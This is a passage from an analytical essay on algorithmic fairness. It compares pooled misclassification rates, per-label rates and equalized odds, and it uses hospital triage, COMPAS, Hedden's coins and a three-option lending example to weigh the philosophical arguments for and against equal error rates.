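A gap therefore means little without a measure of its uncertainty. Dentcheva and Tian note that a fairness ratio of 0.85 might indicate a serious violation with 10,000 samples but be consistent with a perfectly fair classifier with 50 samples. In the hospital's data, the gap of 0.14 on emergencies has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.23. The auditor picked this gap as the largest of nine (three pairs of groups on each of three labels), and allowing for that widens the interval to about 0.02 to 0.26. The data are good evidence that the two age groups differ, but not that they differ by more than 0.10.

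Dentcheva and Tian propose a test that uses all the groups at once. For each true label, they tabulate predictions by group and apply Pearson's chi-square test, which measures how far the counts are from those expected if every group had the same distribution of predictions. Because K labels require K tests, they apply the Bonferroni correction and count the classifier as fair at significance level α only if every p-value exceeds α/K.

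Their version tests equalized odds, but an auditor can merge the predictions into "right" and "wrong" to test per-label misclassification rates instead. The hospital's p-values are then 0.18 for routine cases, 0.13 for urgent ones and 0.0004 for emergencies. At the 5% level the threshold is 0.017, so the classifier fails only on emergencies. An auditor still needs a tolerance, because the test is for exact equality and will fail a classifier over a trivial gap if the sample is very large. It can also miss a large gap when the sample is small.

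### Intersectional groups

A classifier can have no gap by sex and no gap by race but a large gap between combinations of the two. Suppose that, for some true label, it misclassifies 10% of white women and Black men and 30% of white men and Black women, with equal numbers in each group. The error rate is then 20% for women, men, Black people and white people, but the gap between the combined groups is 20 percentage points. Splitting groups more finely never lowers the measured gap, because a group's error rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates.

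However, the cells shrink quickly as attributes are added, since n yes-or-no attributes produce 2ⁿ groups. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups for a European audit with three binary attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. With three labels, this makes 7,776 cells, and even 20 people in each would require more than 155,000 test cases. In practice, some cells will be empty. The auditor should list them, because the maximum over the other cells is not evidence about the empty ones.

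An auditor can compute confidence bounds that allow for the number of groups. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, do this with the bootstrap, which resamples the audit data many times to see how much the estimates vary. Their lower bounds on the groups' disparities all hold at once with a chosen probability, at least in large samples, so an auditor can single out the worst group without a further correction.

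In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) relax the maximum gap, which they define as any group's largest deviation from the average across groups. They prove that, when groups are equally common, the number of samples needed to reliably distinguish a gap of zero from a gap of at least ε grows in proportion to the number of groups divided by ε².

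Their alternative is conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance for the average loss in the worst cases. The auditor averages the deviations over a chosen share of the groups, such as the worst 10%:

CVaR = Σ w(g) Δ(g) / (1 − α).

Here Δ(g) is the deviation of group g and w(g) is its weight. The sum runs over the groups with the largest deviations, up to a total weight of 1 − α, so the worst 10% corresponds to α = 0.9.

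For fixed ε and α, the number of samples needed then grows at most with the square root of the number of groups. The test needs fewer samples because it does not estimate each group's error rate separately. If error rates differ between groups, a classifier will misclassify both people in a pair more often when they come from the same group than when they are picked independently. The test measures this pattern across all the groups together, so a group can contribute evidence with only two people sampled from it. With 50,000 samples and ε = 0.1, Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate that no test of the maximum gap can do much better than guessing once there are 18 binary attributes. For the worst 10% of groups, the corresponding limit is 25 attributes.

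Averaging deviations over the worst groups gives a weaker guarantee than limiting the maximum gap. If 99 of 100 equally weighted groups have the same error rate and the remaining group's is 0.30 higher, the average deviation over the worst ten groups is only about 0.03. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their method could overlook gaps affecting rare groups, and they advise auditors to average over as small a share of the groups as the data allow.

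### The Rawlsian claim and levelling down

Grazioso and colleagues call the maximum gap "deeply rooted in the Rawlsian principle of justice", which they take to mean that a system is only as acceptable as its treatment of the most disadvantaged group. The philosopher John Rawls argued that social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. A measure based on this principle would depend on how well the worst-off group does, but the maximum gap measures how far that group is from the best-off one.

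Suppose an "even" classifier misclassifies 25% of each of two groups, and an "uneven" one misclassifies 10% of one group and 20% of the other. With a tolerance of 0.05, the even classifier passes and the uneven one fails. But both groups do better under the uneven classifier, so it is better by Rawls's principle. The maximum gap is a worst-case measure of inequality between groups, not of disadvantage to any one group, so the claim that it is Rawlsian is mistaken.

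This is an instance of philosophers' levelling-down objection to equality, that one can make people equal by harming the better-off and helping nobody. A designer could do this deliberately by changing one in nine of the uneven classifier's correct answers for the better-served group to wrong ones. That group's error rate would rise to 20% and the gap would vanish.

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a fairness measure should not encourage knowingly wrong predictions. Their example is demographic parity, which can require such predictions even when the true labels are known. Requiring equal misclassification rates never forces a perfect classifier to make wrong predictions, because its gap is already zero. But an imperfect classifier can still reduce its gap by making knowingly wrong predictions.

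Considering accuracy as well as the gap solves only part of the problem. A designer who chooses the most accurate classifier within the tolerance won't add errors if a better classifier also meets the tolerance. But if the even and uneven classifiers are the only candidates, the designer must still choose the even one.

Minimax group fairness is closer to Rawls. Here the designer chooses the classifier with the smallest value of

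max over a of P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a),

which is the error rate of the worst-served group. A per-label version takes the maximum of e(a,k) over labels as well as groups. The worst-served group has an error rate of 0.25 under the even classifier and 0.20 under the uneven one, so the designer picks the uneven one.

Minimax's weakness is that it considers only the worst-served group. Suppose one group is hard to classify, perhaps because its records are poor, and a designer can reduce its error rate from 0.200 to 0.199 only by raising another group's from 0.05 to 0.19. Under minimax, the designer should make this change. The per-label version has the same problem with difficult labels. The highest rate in the hospital's table is 0.27, for the oldest patients with urgent conditions, so a designer using it would work on urgent cases, although the largest gap between groups is in emergencies. Sampling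 error also inflates the highest estimated rate. With four groups of 20 people and a true error rate of 0.20 in each, the highest estimate averages 0.29.

Minimax ranks classifiers but cannot determine whether a given one is good enough. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest a minimum standard that requires sufficient, but not necessarily equal, accuracy for every group. They describe two tests of whether a classifier meets a minimum accuracy, c. Under the "optimist's" test, the classifier is presumed fair and fails only if the upper confidence limit for some group's accuracy is below c. Under the "pessimist's" test, it is presumed unfair and passes only if the lower confidence limit for every group's accuracy is above c.

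With a floor of 0.70 and a group of 20 people, the optimist fails the classifier if it gets 10 or fewer right, and the pessimist passes it only if it gets at least 17 right. The same choice arises with a gap. The hospital's interval for emergencies includes the tolerance of 0.10, so an auditor who presumes fairness would pass the classifier and one who presumes unfairness would fail it. One drawback of a floor is that it permits any inequality above it, so groups with accuracies of 0.71 and 0.99 both clear a floor of 0.70.

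### Choosing the tolerance

Grazioso and colleagues say that practitioners commonly choose a threshold, but they don't recommend a value. Yang and colleagues let the training procedure determine δ. Leaving aside the terms that keep the model simple, and counting all errors equally, their method chooses the classifier and δ together to minimise

misclassification rate + ρδ,

where ρ is the average weight that people place on fairness. In an experiment on sepsis patients they set ρ to 5 for the pooled rate, which means accepting up to five percentage points of extra error to narrow the gap by one point. This only moves the difficulty from δ to ρ, which they chose arbitrarily for the experiment.

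A designer can also choose ε based on the harm a gap would cause. If a hospital sees 2,000 emergency patients from one group each year, an error rate 0.05 higher than the other group's means 100 more mistakes a year. Since mistakes about emergencies matter more, the hospital might set ε at 0.02 for emergencies and 0.10 for routine cases.

An absolute tolerance can be too lenient when errors are rare. Error rates of 0.01 and 0.04 are within 0.05 of each other, but the classifier makes four times as many mistakes per person in one group as in the other. The tolerance ε also determines how much data the auditor needs, because a small test set can produce a gap larger than ε by chance.

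The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and take appropriate measures, but it prescribes neither a fairness metric nor a numerical threshold. According to Grazioso and colleagues, it does not specify the set of labels either, so a provider could formally meet the duty by running a binary test on a multi-class system. They also report that, under a 2026 amending regulation, these duties will apply to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027.

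EU non-discrimination law has no fixed tolerance either. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a "particular disadvantage" without objective justification, and courts decide whether a practice meets that definition. A statistical gap can shift the burden of proof to the organisation accused of discrimination. Keeping the gap below a tolerance the organisation chose itself does not establish that the classifier is lawful.

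## The case for equal misclassification rates and the objections to it

If a classifier misclassifies a larger share of one group than of another, the first group gets worse service from the same system. Zafar and colleagues regard this as an unfair disadvantage. Critics reply that a fair classifier can have unequal error rates, because one group's cases may be harder to classify.

### The argument from disparate mistreatment

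Zafar and colleagues compare disparate mistreatment with two older ideas from discrimination law. Disparate treatment means giving different decisions to people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as sex. Disparate impact means one group benefits from the decisions more often than another, whatever the reason.

Zafar and colleagues recommend equal misclassification rates for cases where someone can check whether a decision was right. Police who search a pedestrian, for example, find out whether that person has a weapon. If more men than women carry weapons, stopping more men is justified, and a rule requiring equal stop rates would ignore that. In hiring, a rule requiring equal selection rates could turn away qualified candidates, which they call reverse discrimination. Equal misclassification rates don't require equal stop or hiring rates, because only wrong decisions count.

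A classifier that makes no mistakes always has equal misclassification rates across groups, but it fails demographic parity whenever base rates differ. Comparing misclassification rates also does not require anyone to decide which label is favourable. This suits recognition and diagnosis, where any wrong answer is a failure of service. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, mention commercial programs that had difficulty identifying the gender of dark-skinned people from images. In that task, neither label is better to receive than the other, so only correctness matters.

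The cases for equal pooled rates and equal per-label rates rest on different moral ideas, so an objection to one may not apply to the other. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) sets out both ideas for binary predictions before rejecting them. One is that a system should not be less accurate for one group than for another, which supports equal pooled rates. The other is that people who are alike in the relevant respect should, on balance, get the same treatment, which supports equal rates among people with the same true label.

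### Infra-marginality

Let pₖ(x) be the probability that a person with features x has true label k. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule gives each person the most probable label, and it is wrong with probability 1 − maxₖ pₖ(x). A group's pooled misclassification rate is the average of this over its members:

P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a) = E[1 − maxₖ pₖ(X) | A = a].

Suppose there are three labels. For everyone in an easy group, the most probable label has probability 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. For everyone in a hard group, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Predicting each person's most probable label minimizes errors in both groups, but it misclassifies 10% of the easy group and 60% of the hard group.

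No classifier using the same features can misclassify fewer than 60% of the hard group, so a designer can equalise the rates only by raising the easy group's misclassification rate. Raising it to 60% would require giving 59% of the easy group a label that has a 5% chance of being right.

The effect on the per-label rates depends on which label is the most probable one. It might vary from person to person, with each label the most probable for a third of each group, or it might be the same label for everyone:

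| Most probable label | Group | Base rates | Pooled rate | Per-label rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies between people | Easy | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Varies between people | Hard | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 |
| Same for everyone | Easy | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Same for everyone | Hard | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0, 1, 1 |

The pooled gap is 0.50 in both versions. The per-label gap is 0.50 in the version where the most probable label varies and zero in the version where it is the same for everyone. It is zero there only because the classifier gives everyone the same label, and so misclassifies everyone whose true label is one of the other two.

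Economists and statisticians call this problem infra-marginality, and Corbett-Davies and Goel made it central to the debate about algorithms. They consider decisions with two options, such as detaining or releasing a defendant before trial. The decision-maker estimates each person's risk and detains everyone above a threshold, which depends on how harmful each of the two mistakes would be. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, the threshold is 50%.

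Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that fairness depends mainly on whether the same threshold applies to everyone. Error rates also depend on people whose risk is far from that threshold, and so on how risk is distributed within each group. They conclude that a gap in error rates reflects the groups' risks more than the quality of the decisions.

In a later version of the same paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with diabetes screening. They estimated risk from age, body mass index and race in a survey of about 15,000 US adults. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among white Americans (9%). If doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they test 79% of the Asian Americans who do not have diabetes and 67% of the white Americans who do not. To equalise these false positive rates, doctors would have to leave some higher-risk people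 untested or test some lower-risk people for whom the test isn't worthwhile.

They also prove that, for almost every set of continuous risk distributions, no decision rule that maximises total benefit has exactly equal false positive rates across groups. "Almost every" means that a randomly drawn set has zero probability of being an exception. The theorem doesn't cover a perfect classifier, for which every risk is 0 or 1. It also sets no minimum size for the gap, so an optimal rule may still pass a test that allows small differences.

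Error rates can also change without any change in how the classifier treats anyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors charging more Black people with minor drug offences and courts releasing these low-risk defendants. Suppose a court had been detaining 200 of the 800 Black defendants who would not reoffend. If 200 more such defendants arrive and the court releases them all, the false positive rate falls from 25% to 20%, although the new charging policy arguably harms Black people.

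### Where the difficulty comes from

A rule is only the best possible for a given set of features, and the designers chose those features. A triage classifier might misclassify more patients aged 70 and over because their illnesses are harder to tell apart. But if the cause is that the designers chose symptoms typical of younger patients, or trained the classifier on few older ones, they are at least partly responsible for the gap.

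Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that the choice of features can be discriminatory. They describe a bank that estimates the risk of default from an applicant's neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. Its estimates may be right on average for each neighbourhood, but the bank will refuse creditworthy people who live where default rates are high. They also accept that a feature can predict well for one group and badly for another, and that the image programs may have failed because their training data had too few dark-skinned faces.

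Corbett-Davies and Goel deny that unequal false positive rates are a reliable sign of poor information. Hardt and colleagues argued that requiring equal rates gives designers a reason to collect better data on the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel tested this idea with data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. The probability that a random reoffender had a higher risk score than a random non-reoffender was 0.76 among Black defendants and 0.75 among white defendants. By this measure, the predictions were about equally informative for both groups, although the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants.

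They then deliberately made the scores for Black defendants less informative by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates became equal once the quality measure fell to 0.57, barely better than chance at 0.50. A designer could therefore equalize false positive rates by discarding information.

An auditor needs other evidence to find out why a gap exists. In the earlier hospital example, the classifier misclassified 24% of emergency patients aged 70 and over and 10% of those aged 40 to 69. The hospital could run several checks:

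| Check | Sign of poor data or features | Sign of harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Add older patients to the training data | Their error rate keeps falling | Their error rate stays the same |
| Train a separate model for older patients | It beats the shared model | It does no better |
| Compare predicted probabilities with outcomes | They match for one age group only | They match for both |
| Add a measurement, such as a blood test | The gap narrows | The gap remains |
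| Ask specialists to examine a sample | They make far fewer mistakes | They struggle with the same patients |

Suppose the blood test cuts the error rate from 24% to 12% for the oldest patients and from 10% to 9% for the others. The gap falls from 14 percentage points to 3, so most of the gap came from a missing measurement. Predicted probabilities that match actual outcome rates are the weakest sign of harder cases, because the bank's neighbourhood scores could pass that check too. No check can prove that the cases are inherently hard, since a better, untried measurement may exist.

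### Hedden's coins

Hedden's argument avoids disputes about data by using a case with no hidden features. Each person receives a coin at random, and the coin's label correctly states its chance of landing heads. Each person then goes to one of two rooms at random. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 0.5 and tails if it is below. Hedden assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

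| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on the coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Wrong predictions for those people | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Wrong predictions for people whose coins land tails | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| All wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The pooled rates are 0.20 and 0.40, and the largest per-label gap is 0.30. The base rates are equal in the example, so unequal base rates cannot explain these gaps. The algorithm ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant fact and predicts as accurately as possible. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair and that equal error rates are therefore not necessary for fairness. The algorithm satisfies only one of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers. That criterion, calibration, requires a given risk score to correspond to the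 same actual frequency in every group.

In this argument, Hedden considers only whether an algorithm is unfair to individuals because of their group. An algorithm can be fair in this sense even if society is unjust or people use its predictions unjustly. The remedy may then be to change something other than the algorithm, just as a city could keep a congestion charge and cut taxes for low earners.

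Hedden accepts that the example is unrealistic, since rooms have no history of oppression and don't affect how coins land. If someone dealt these 40 coins at random, 20 to a room, the odds against all the clear-cut coins ending up in one room and all the doubtful ones in the other would be about 69 billion to one. One possible case is still enough to refute a claim of necessity, but these odds suggest that a large gap between real groups needs an explanation, which might involve unfairness.

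### Long's argument against equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, makes a more direct case against error rates, starting from COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict rearrest. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called COMPAS biased against Black people. Its makers replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both races. The top three rows below are the figures that Long reports, and the pooled rates follow from them:

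| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk among those not rearrested | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled lower risk among those rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share rearrested | 51% | 39% |
| Pooled misclassification rate | 36% | 33% |

COMPAS's per-label error rates for Black and white defendants differ by about 20 percentage points, but its overall misclassification rates differ by only about 3, because its higher false positive rate for Black defendants is largely offset by its higher false negative rate for white defendants. An auditor who tolerates gaps of up to 5 points would pass COMPAS on the overall rate but fail it on the per-label rates.

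Long argues that a false positive rate does not measure anyone's risk of unfair treatment. In his main example, a teacher grades two sections of a course in which every paper deserves either an A or a B. The first section has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the second has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first section, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in the second, of which 4 are wrong, so a B is right 80% of the time in both. The false positive rate, which is the share of A papers wrongly given a B, is 10% in the first section and 40% in the second.

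Filbert, a student in the second section who deserved an A, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the first section, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. If a gap gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody has a complaint based on it, and without such a complaint the gap is not unfair. Filbert might even prefer the section with the higher rate if the teacher marked the first section more harshly. If 3 of the first section's 12 Bs were wrong, for example, its false positive rate would still be only 15%.

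The one flaw in Long's figures is that A grades are less reliable in the second section, where 4 of 10 are wrong, than in the first, where 2 of 20 are. If each grade were equally reliable in both sections, the gap between the false positive rates would be even wider, at 10% and about 49%.

Long also argues that equalising the rates can require absurd changes. The teacher would have to raise grades in the second section or lower them in the first. If a city used COMPAS scores to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, it would have to set a higher threshold for Black applicants, so fewer of them would receive it.

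According to Long, equal rates seem fair because people confuse prediction with a lottery. Suppose 150 people are short enough for a caving trip, everyone knows who they are, and 30 of them must stay at home. Fairness then requires giving men and women the same chance of a place. But a decision-maker who doesn't know who is short enough can't equalise these chances directly, and can only apply different thresholds to men and women.

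The argument about preferences depends on the source of the gap. It works for Filbert because his section doesn't affect how the teacher reads his paper. But if a program misclassifies a dark-skinned woman's photograph because its designers trained it mostly on lighter faces, the argument fails, since she has a reason to wish that the program worked as well for her as for others. Long would accept her complaint, because he allows people to object to an unnecessarily high risk of error, but he would say that it concerns the inaccuracy and not the gap.

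Long treats calibration as necessary for fairness once the thresholds are right. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* denies that calibration is necessary, arguing that people don't regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias and have no reason to judge algorithms differently. If so, designers may sometimes sacrifice calibration to reduce a gap in false positive rates. This would remove one obstacle to equalising error rates but wouldn't show that fairness requires equal error rates.

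### Replies to the coin argument

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that Hedden's algorithm is fair but deny that the result applies to most real classifiers. Hedden's algorithm uses a label that describes each coin individually, but a lender has no such label for an applicant and predicts from what similar people did.

Some argue that it matters morally whether a decision about a person is based on that person's own behaviour or on other people's. An insurer, for example, could set a driver's premium from the driver's own record or from the accidents of people of the same age and sex. The second method conflicts with a principle that several philosophers defend, that one should treat people as individuals. Stronger reasons can override this principle, as when a doctor uses statistics about similar patients to save a life.

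Viganò and colleagues argue that because predictions based on other people need a justification, that justification may come with conditions. One condition might be that the harm from misclassification is proportionate across groups, and a criterion such as equalized odds might ensure this. They claim only that the coin example doesn't rule this criterion out, not that they know it is the right one.

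Hedden's second example weakens this reply. The people assessed by any well-calibrated algorithm that predicts reoffending could be randomly assigned to two rooms. Error rates may differ between the rooms, but nobody would say that the algorithm is unfair to people because of their room. Such an algorithm could well be trained on other people's records. The condition of proportionate harm must therefore depend on something special about groups such as races and sexes, which a right to be treated as an individual doesn't supply. Equal error rates wouldn't restore that right either, since the insurer would still be judging drivers by other people's accidents.

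Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends error rates as a measure of fairness on different grounds. Hellman argues that whether a score is equally accurate for two groups matters for what to believe, but fairness usually concerns what to do, which depends on the consequences of mistakes. In one example, a doctor treats a baby for rabies after learning that a bat had been in the house, although the baby almost certainly doesn't have it, because failing to treat a real case would be fatal.

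Hellman doesn't conclude that every gap in accuracy is unfair. Suppose an exam reflects women's knowledge more accurately than men's. We would need to know whether it gives men worse grades than they deserve, better grades, or some of each before calling it unfair to them. This is a strong objection to relying on the pooled rate, which counts grades that are too low and grades that are too high alike as mistakes.

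Hellman prefers to measure the ratio of false positives to false negatives. A difference in this ratio between groups is a reason to suspect unfairness, though not unfair in itself, because the decision-maker may be weighing the two mistakes differently for different groups. In the COMPAS figures, the ratio of the two error rates is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. However, the suspicion can be mistaken, since Hedden's coins give ratios of 3 and 1 with no unfairness.

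### From two outcomes to several

Most of these arguments concern binary predictions, for which equal per-label rates are the same as equalized odds. Hedden's argument extends easily to more than two outcomes if weighted three-sided dice, each marked with its true probabilities, replace the coins. Suppose the most likely side has probability 0.9 on every die in one room and 0.4 on every die in the other. If each side is the most likely one equally often, the pooled and per-label gaps between the rooms are both 0.50.

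Thresholds are harder to extend to more than two options. A choice between two options has one margin, but a lender choosing between a full loan, a small loan and a refusal can have three, one for each pair of options. To check that the lender applies the same standard to women and men, an auditor would have to compare borderline cases at each margin. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' theorem also covers only two options and isn't about the pooled rate. Its reasoning still applies, because two groups with different distributions of probabilities would have exactly equal average error rates only by coincidence. Equal per-label rates would usually require a separate coincidence for each label.

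The finding that worse information can equalise error rates applies only partly to the pooled rate. If a classifier always picks the most probable label, ignoring information about a group's members can never lower that group's expected pooled rate. Merging people with different probabilities gives them all the same label, which can't be right more often than choosing the best label for each. The rate for a single label can still fall. For example, labelling everyone in the group "routine" reduces the error rate for routine patients to zero while misclassifying every urgent patient.

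Hellman's ratio has no single counterpart when there are more than two outcomes, because even three labels allow six kinds of mistake. The per-label rates show whether the mistakes affect strong or weak students, which partly answers the question about the exam, but they don't show whether a middling student's grade was too high or too low.

| Argument | Pooled rate | Per-label rate |
|---|---|---|
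| Infra-marginality | Applies | Applies, except in special cases such as one label for everyone |
| Hedden's coins | Applies | Applies |
| Long's argument about preferences | Applies | Applies |
| Worse information can lower the rate | Fails if the rule picks the most probable label | Applies to single labels |
| Hellman's exam | Applies | Applies in part |
| Viganò and colleagues' reply | Leaves equal rates possible as a requirement | Leaves equal rates possible as a requirement |

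Long's argument about preferences concerned false positives, but it also applies to the overall misclassification rate. A person's risk of a wrong label depends on that person's features and is a different quantity from the group's average, whether that average covers the whole group or only members with the same true label.

### Unfair in itself, or evidence of unfairness

Hedden, Long and Hellman disagree about much else, but all three accept that a gap in error rates can be evidence of unfairness. According to Hedden, such a gap may indicate that an algorithm relies on group membership or on proxies for it. The strength of the evidence depends on the groups' base rates and on how many clear and doubtful cases each group contains.

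The evidential view is better supported. The coin example is compelling, and the view that a gap is unfair in itself also faces the levelling-down objection. Viganò and colleagues show at most that some error-rate condition might be necessary for predictions about people, but give no reason to think one is.

A gap can do harm even when the classifier is fair in Hedden's sense. Long notes that when courts needlessly detain a large share of a community, the damage may grow faster than the number of people detained. Other people may also draw hostile conclusions from a group's high error rate. Someone who cares how burdens are distributed can object to these effects without claiming that the classifier discriminates. The remedy need not change the classifier's predictions. A hospital could send uncertain cases to a doctor, which would reduce mistakes in the hard group without adding any in the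 easy one.

Recent work has moved away from searching for one correct criterion. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that one must examine the organisations that use the algorithms. This objection applies to calibration as much as to error rates. Grazioso and colleagues still think a criterion has to be chosen, but they consider the choice normative and dependent on the problem. When a disease is more common in one sex, for example, they see little reason to require equal rates of diagnosis, and they consider error rates and the reliability of predictions more relevant.

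These positions conflict less than they seem to if a gap is only evidence of unfairness. If a nurse examines every patient over 70 whatever label the classifier gives, the hospital's gap of 14 percentage points in emergencies may have little effect on anyone's care. The same gap means more older patients with emergencies are left in the wrong queue if the label alone decides who waits.

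## The case for equalized odds and for counting each kind of mistake

A misclassification rate counts every mistake alike. If an applicant could repay a full loan, offering a small one and refusing a loan are both mistakes, but refusing does more harm. A lender can therefore have the same misclassification rate for two groups while making most of the more harmful mistakes about one of them. Equalized odds detects this difference because it compares the groups on each kind of mistake separately.

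### What a misclassification rate adds together

As the hospital example showed, equal pooled rates can hide unequal per-label rates. In an extreme case from Grazioso and colleagues, a lender approves two men and refuses two women, although only one man and one woman could repay, and the pooled rates are still equal.

With three or more labels, the per-label rate has a similar limitation, because it adds up all the wrong answers given to people with the same true label.

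Sabato and colleagues considered requiring only that the diagonals of the groups' confusion matrices be equal, but rejected the idea because, they argue, a fair classifier should not make different types of mistakes for different groups. If a patient gets a wrong diagnosis, for example, it matters which one. Dentcheva and Tian likewise object that groups with the same share of correct answers can have very different distributions of errors.

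The argument depends on some wrong answers being worse than others. That is obviously true of loans and diagnoses, but it isn't true of every task.

### Two groups of 900 applicants

Suppose a lender assesses 900 applicants from each of two groups, a and b:

| True label | Group | Predicted full loan | Predicted small loan | Predicted refusal | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loan | a | 350 | 100 | 0 | 100/450 |
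| Full loan | b | 210 | 0 | 60 | 60/270 |
| Small loan | a | 0 | 210 | 60 | 60/270 |
| Small loan | b | 100 | 350 | 0 | 100/450 |
| Refusal | a | 0 | 40 | 140 | 40/180 |
| Refusal | b | 40 | 0 | 140 | 40/180 |

In both groups, the lender misclassifies 2/9 of all applicants and 2/9 of those with each true label, so the pooled and per-label gaps are both zero. The demographic parity gap is zero too, because each group gets 350 full loans, 350 small loans and 200 refusals.

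The equalized odds gap is the largest difference between groups in any cell of the row-normalised confusion matrices. Here it is 2/9. Among people who could repay a small loan, for example, the lender refuses 60 of 270 in group a and nobody in group b. Every kind of mistake the lender makes in one group is absent from the other.

The chi-square test that Dentcheva and Tian propose detects this easily. Applied to the three predictions, it gives statistics of 160, 160 and 80 for the three true labels, each with two degrees of freedom. Chance can't plausibly explain values this large. If an auditor merges the predictions into "right" and "wrong", the statistic is zero for every label.

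The lender gives 160 people in group a and 60 in group b less credit than they could repay. Equalized odds would not necessarily make these numbers equal, because they also depend on base rates. If the lender made each kind of mistake at group b's rates in both groups, equalized odds would hold, but 100 people in group a and 60 in group b would still get too little credit, because more people in group a could repay a full loan.

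We also can't tell from the numbers which group is worse off. In group a, 100 of the 160 downgraded people still got a small loan, while in group b, all 60 downgraded people could have repaid a full loan and got nothing.

### How far apart the two gaps can be

Write r(a,k,j) for P(Ŷ = j | A = a, Y = k), the share of group a's members with true label k who receive prediction j. Let M be the per-label gap and E the equalized odds gap:

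M = max over k, a and b of |e(a,k) − e(b,k)|

E = max over k, j, a and b of |r(a,k,j) − r(b,k,j)|.

The per-label gap M never exceeds the equalized odds gap E. Since e(a,k) = 1 − r(a,k,k), two groups' error rates on label k differ by exactly as much as their diagonal cells do, and E is the largest difference over all cells, including the diagonal ones. A classifier that fails a per-label test therefore also fails an equalized odds test with the same tolerance. The pooled gap, however, can be positive even when E is zero.

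Off-diagonal equality, which requires only the cells for wrong predictions to match across groups, implies equalized odds because each row sums to one. Grazioso and colleagues stress that this holds only for exact equality. If each off-diagonal cell may differ by up to ε, the diagonal cells may differ by up to (K − 1)ε, since the differences can all go in the same direction. With ten labels and a tolerance of 0.02, a classifier could pass an off-diagonal test even if one group's error rate on some label were 18 percentage points higher than another's, so an auditor should check the diagonal as well.

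The classifier's accuracy limits how much a misclassification rate can hide. For a wrong label j, r(a,k,j) is one of the terms that add up to e(a,k), so it lies between 0 and e(a,k). Two groups' values can therefore differ by at most the larger of their error rates:

|r(a,k,j) − r(b,k,j)| ≤ max(e(a,k), e(b,k)).

The same limit applies to the diagonal cells, because they differ by |e(a,k) − e(b,k)|. Together these results give

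M ≤ E ≤ the highest per-label misclassification rate in any group.

An auditor who has only the per-label rates can use this to set lower and upper limits on the equalized odds gap. In the earlier hospital audit, the largest per-label gap was 0.14 and the highest rate was 0.27, so the equalized odds gap lies between those figures. For the 900-person groups, the limits are 0 and 2/9, and the actual gap is 2/9. If the lender misclassified only 3% of the people with each label, the gap could not exceed 0.03.

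However, this limit applies to the size of the difference, not its pattern. A lender with a 3% error rate in both groups could still make only wrongful refusals in one and only excessive loans in the other. With a million applicants per group, this would affect 30,000 people in each.

### Classwise and mean equalized odds

Some criteria merge certain kinds of mistake but not all of them. Putzel and Lee call equalized odds "term-by-term" equality of odds, to distinguish it from a "classwise" version. Classwise odds requires equal diagonals and, for each label c, equal values of

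P(Ŷ = c | A = a, Y ≠ c).

The false detection rate, as Putzel and Lee call it, is the share of people with a true label other than c who receive label c. The similarly named false discovery rate is instead a share of the people who receive label c. The formula in the main text of Putzel and Lee's paper conditions on the prediction being wrong, but their derivation uses the definition given here.

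For the two groups of 900, the false detection rates are:

| Predicted label | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Full loan | 0/450 = 0 | 140/630 = 0.22 |
| Small loan | 140/630 = 0.22 | 0/450 = 0 |
| Refusal | 60/720 = 0.08 | 60/720 = 0.08 |

The lender therefore also fails classwise odds. Classwise odds has the advantage of needing fewer comparisons. With ten labels and two groups, it needs 20, compared with 90 for equalized odds.

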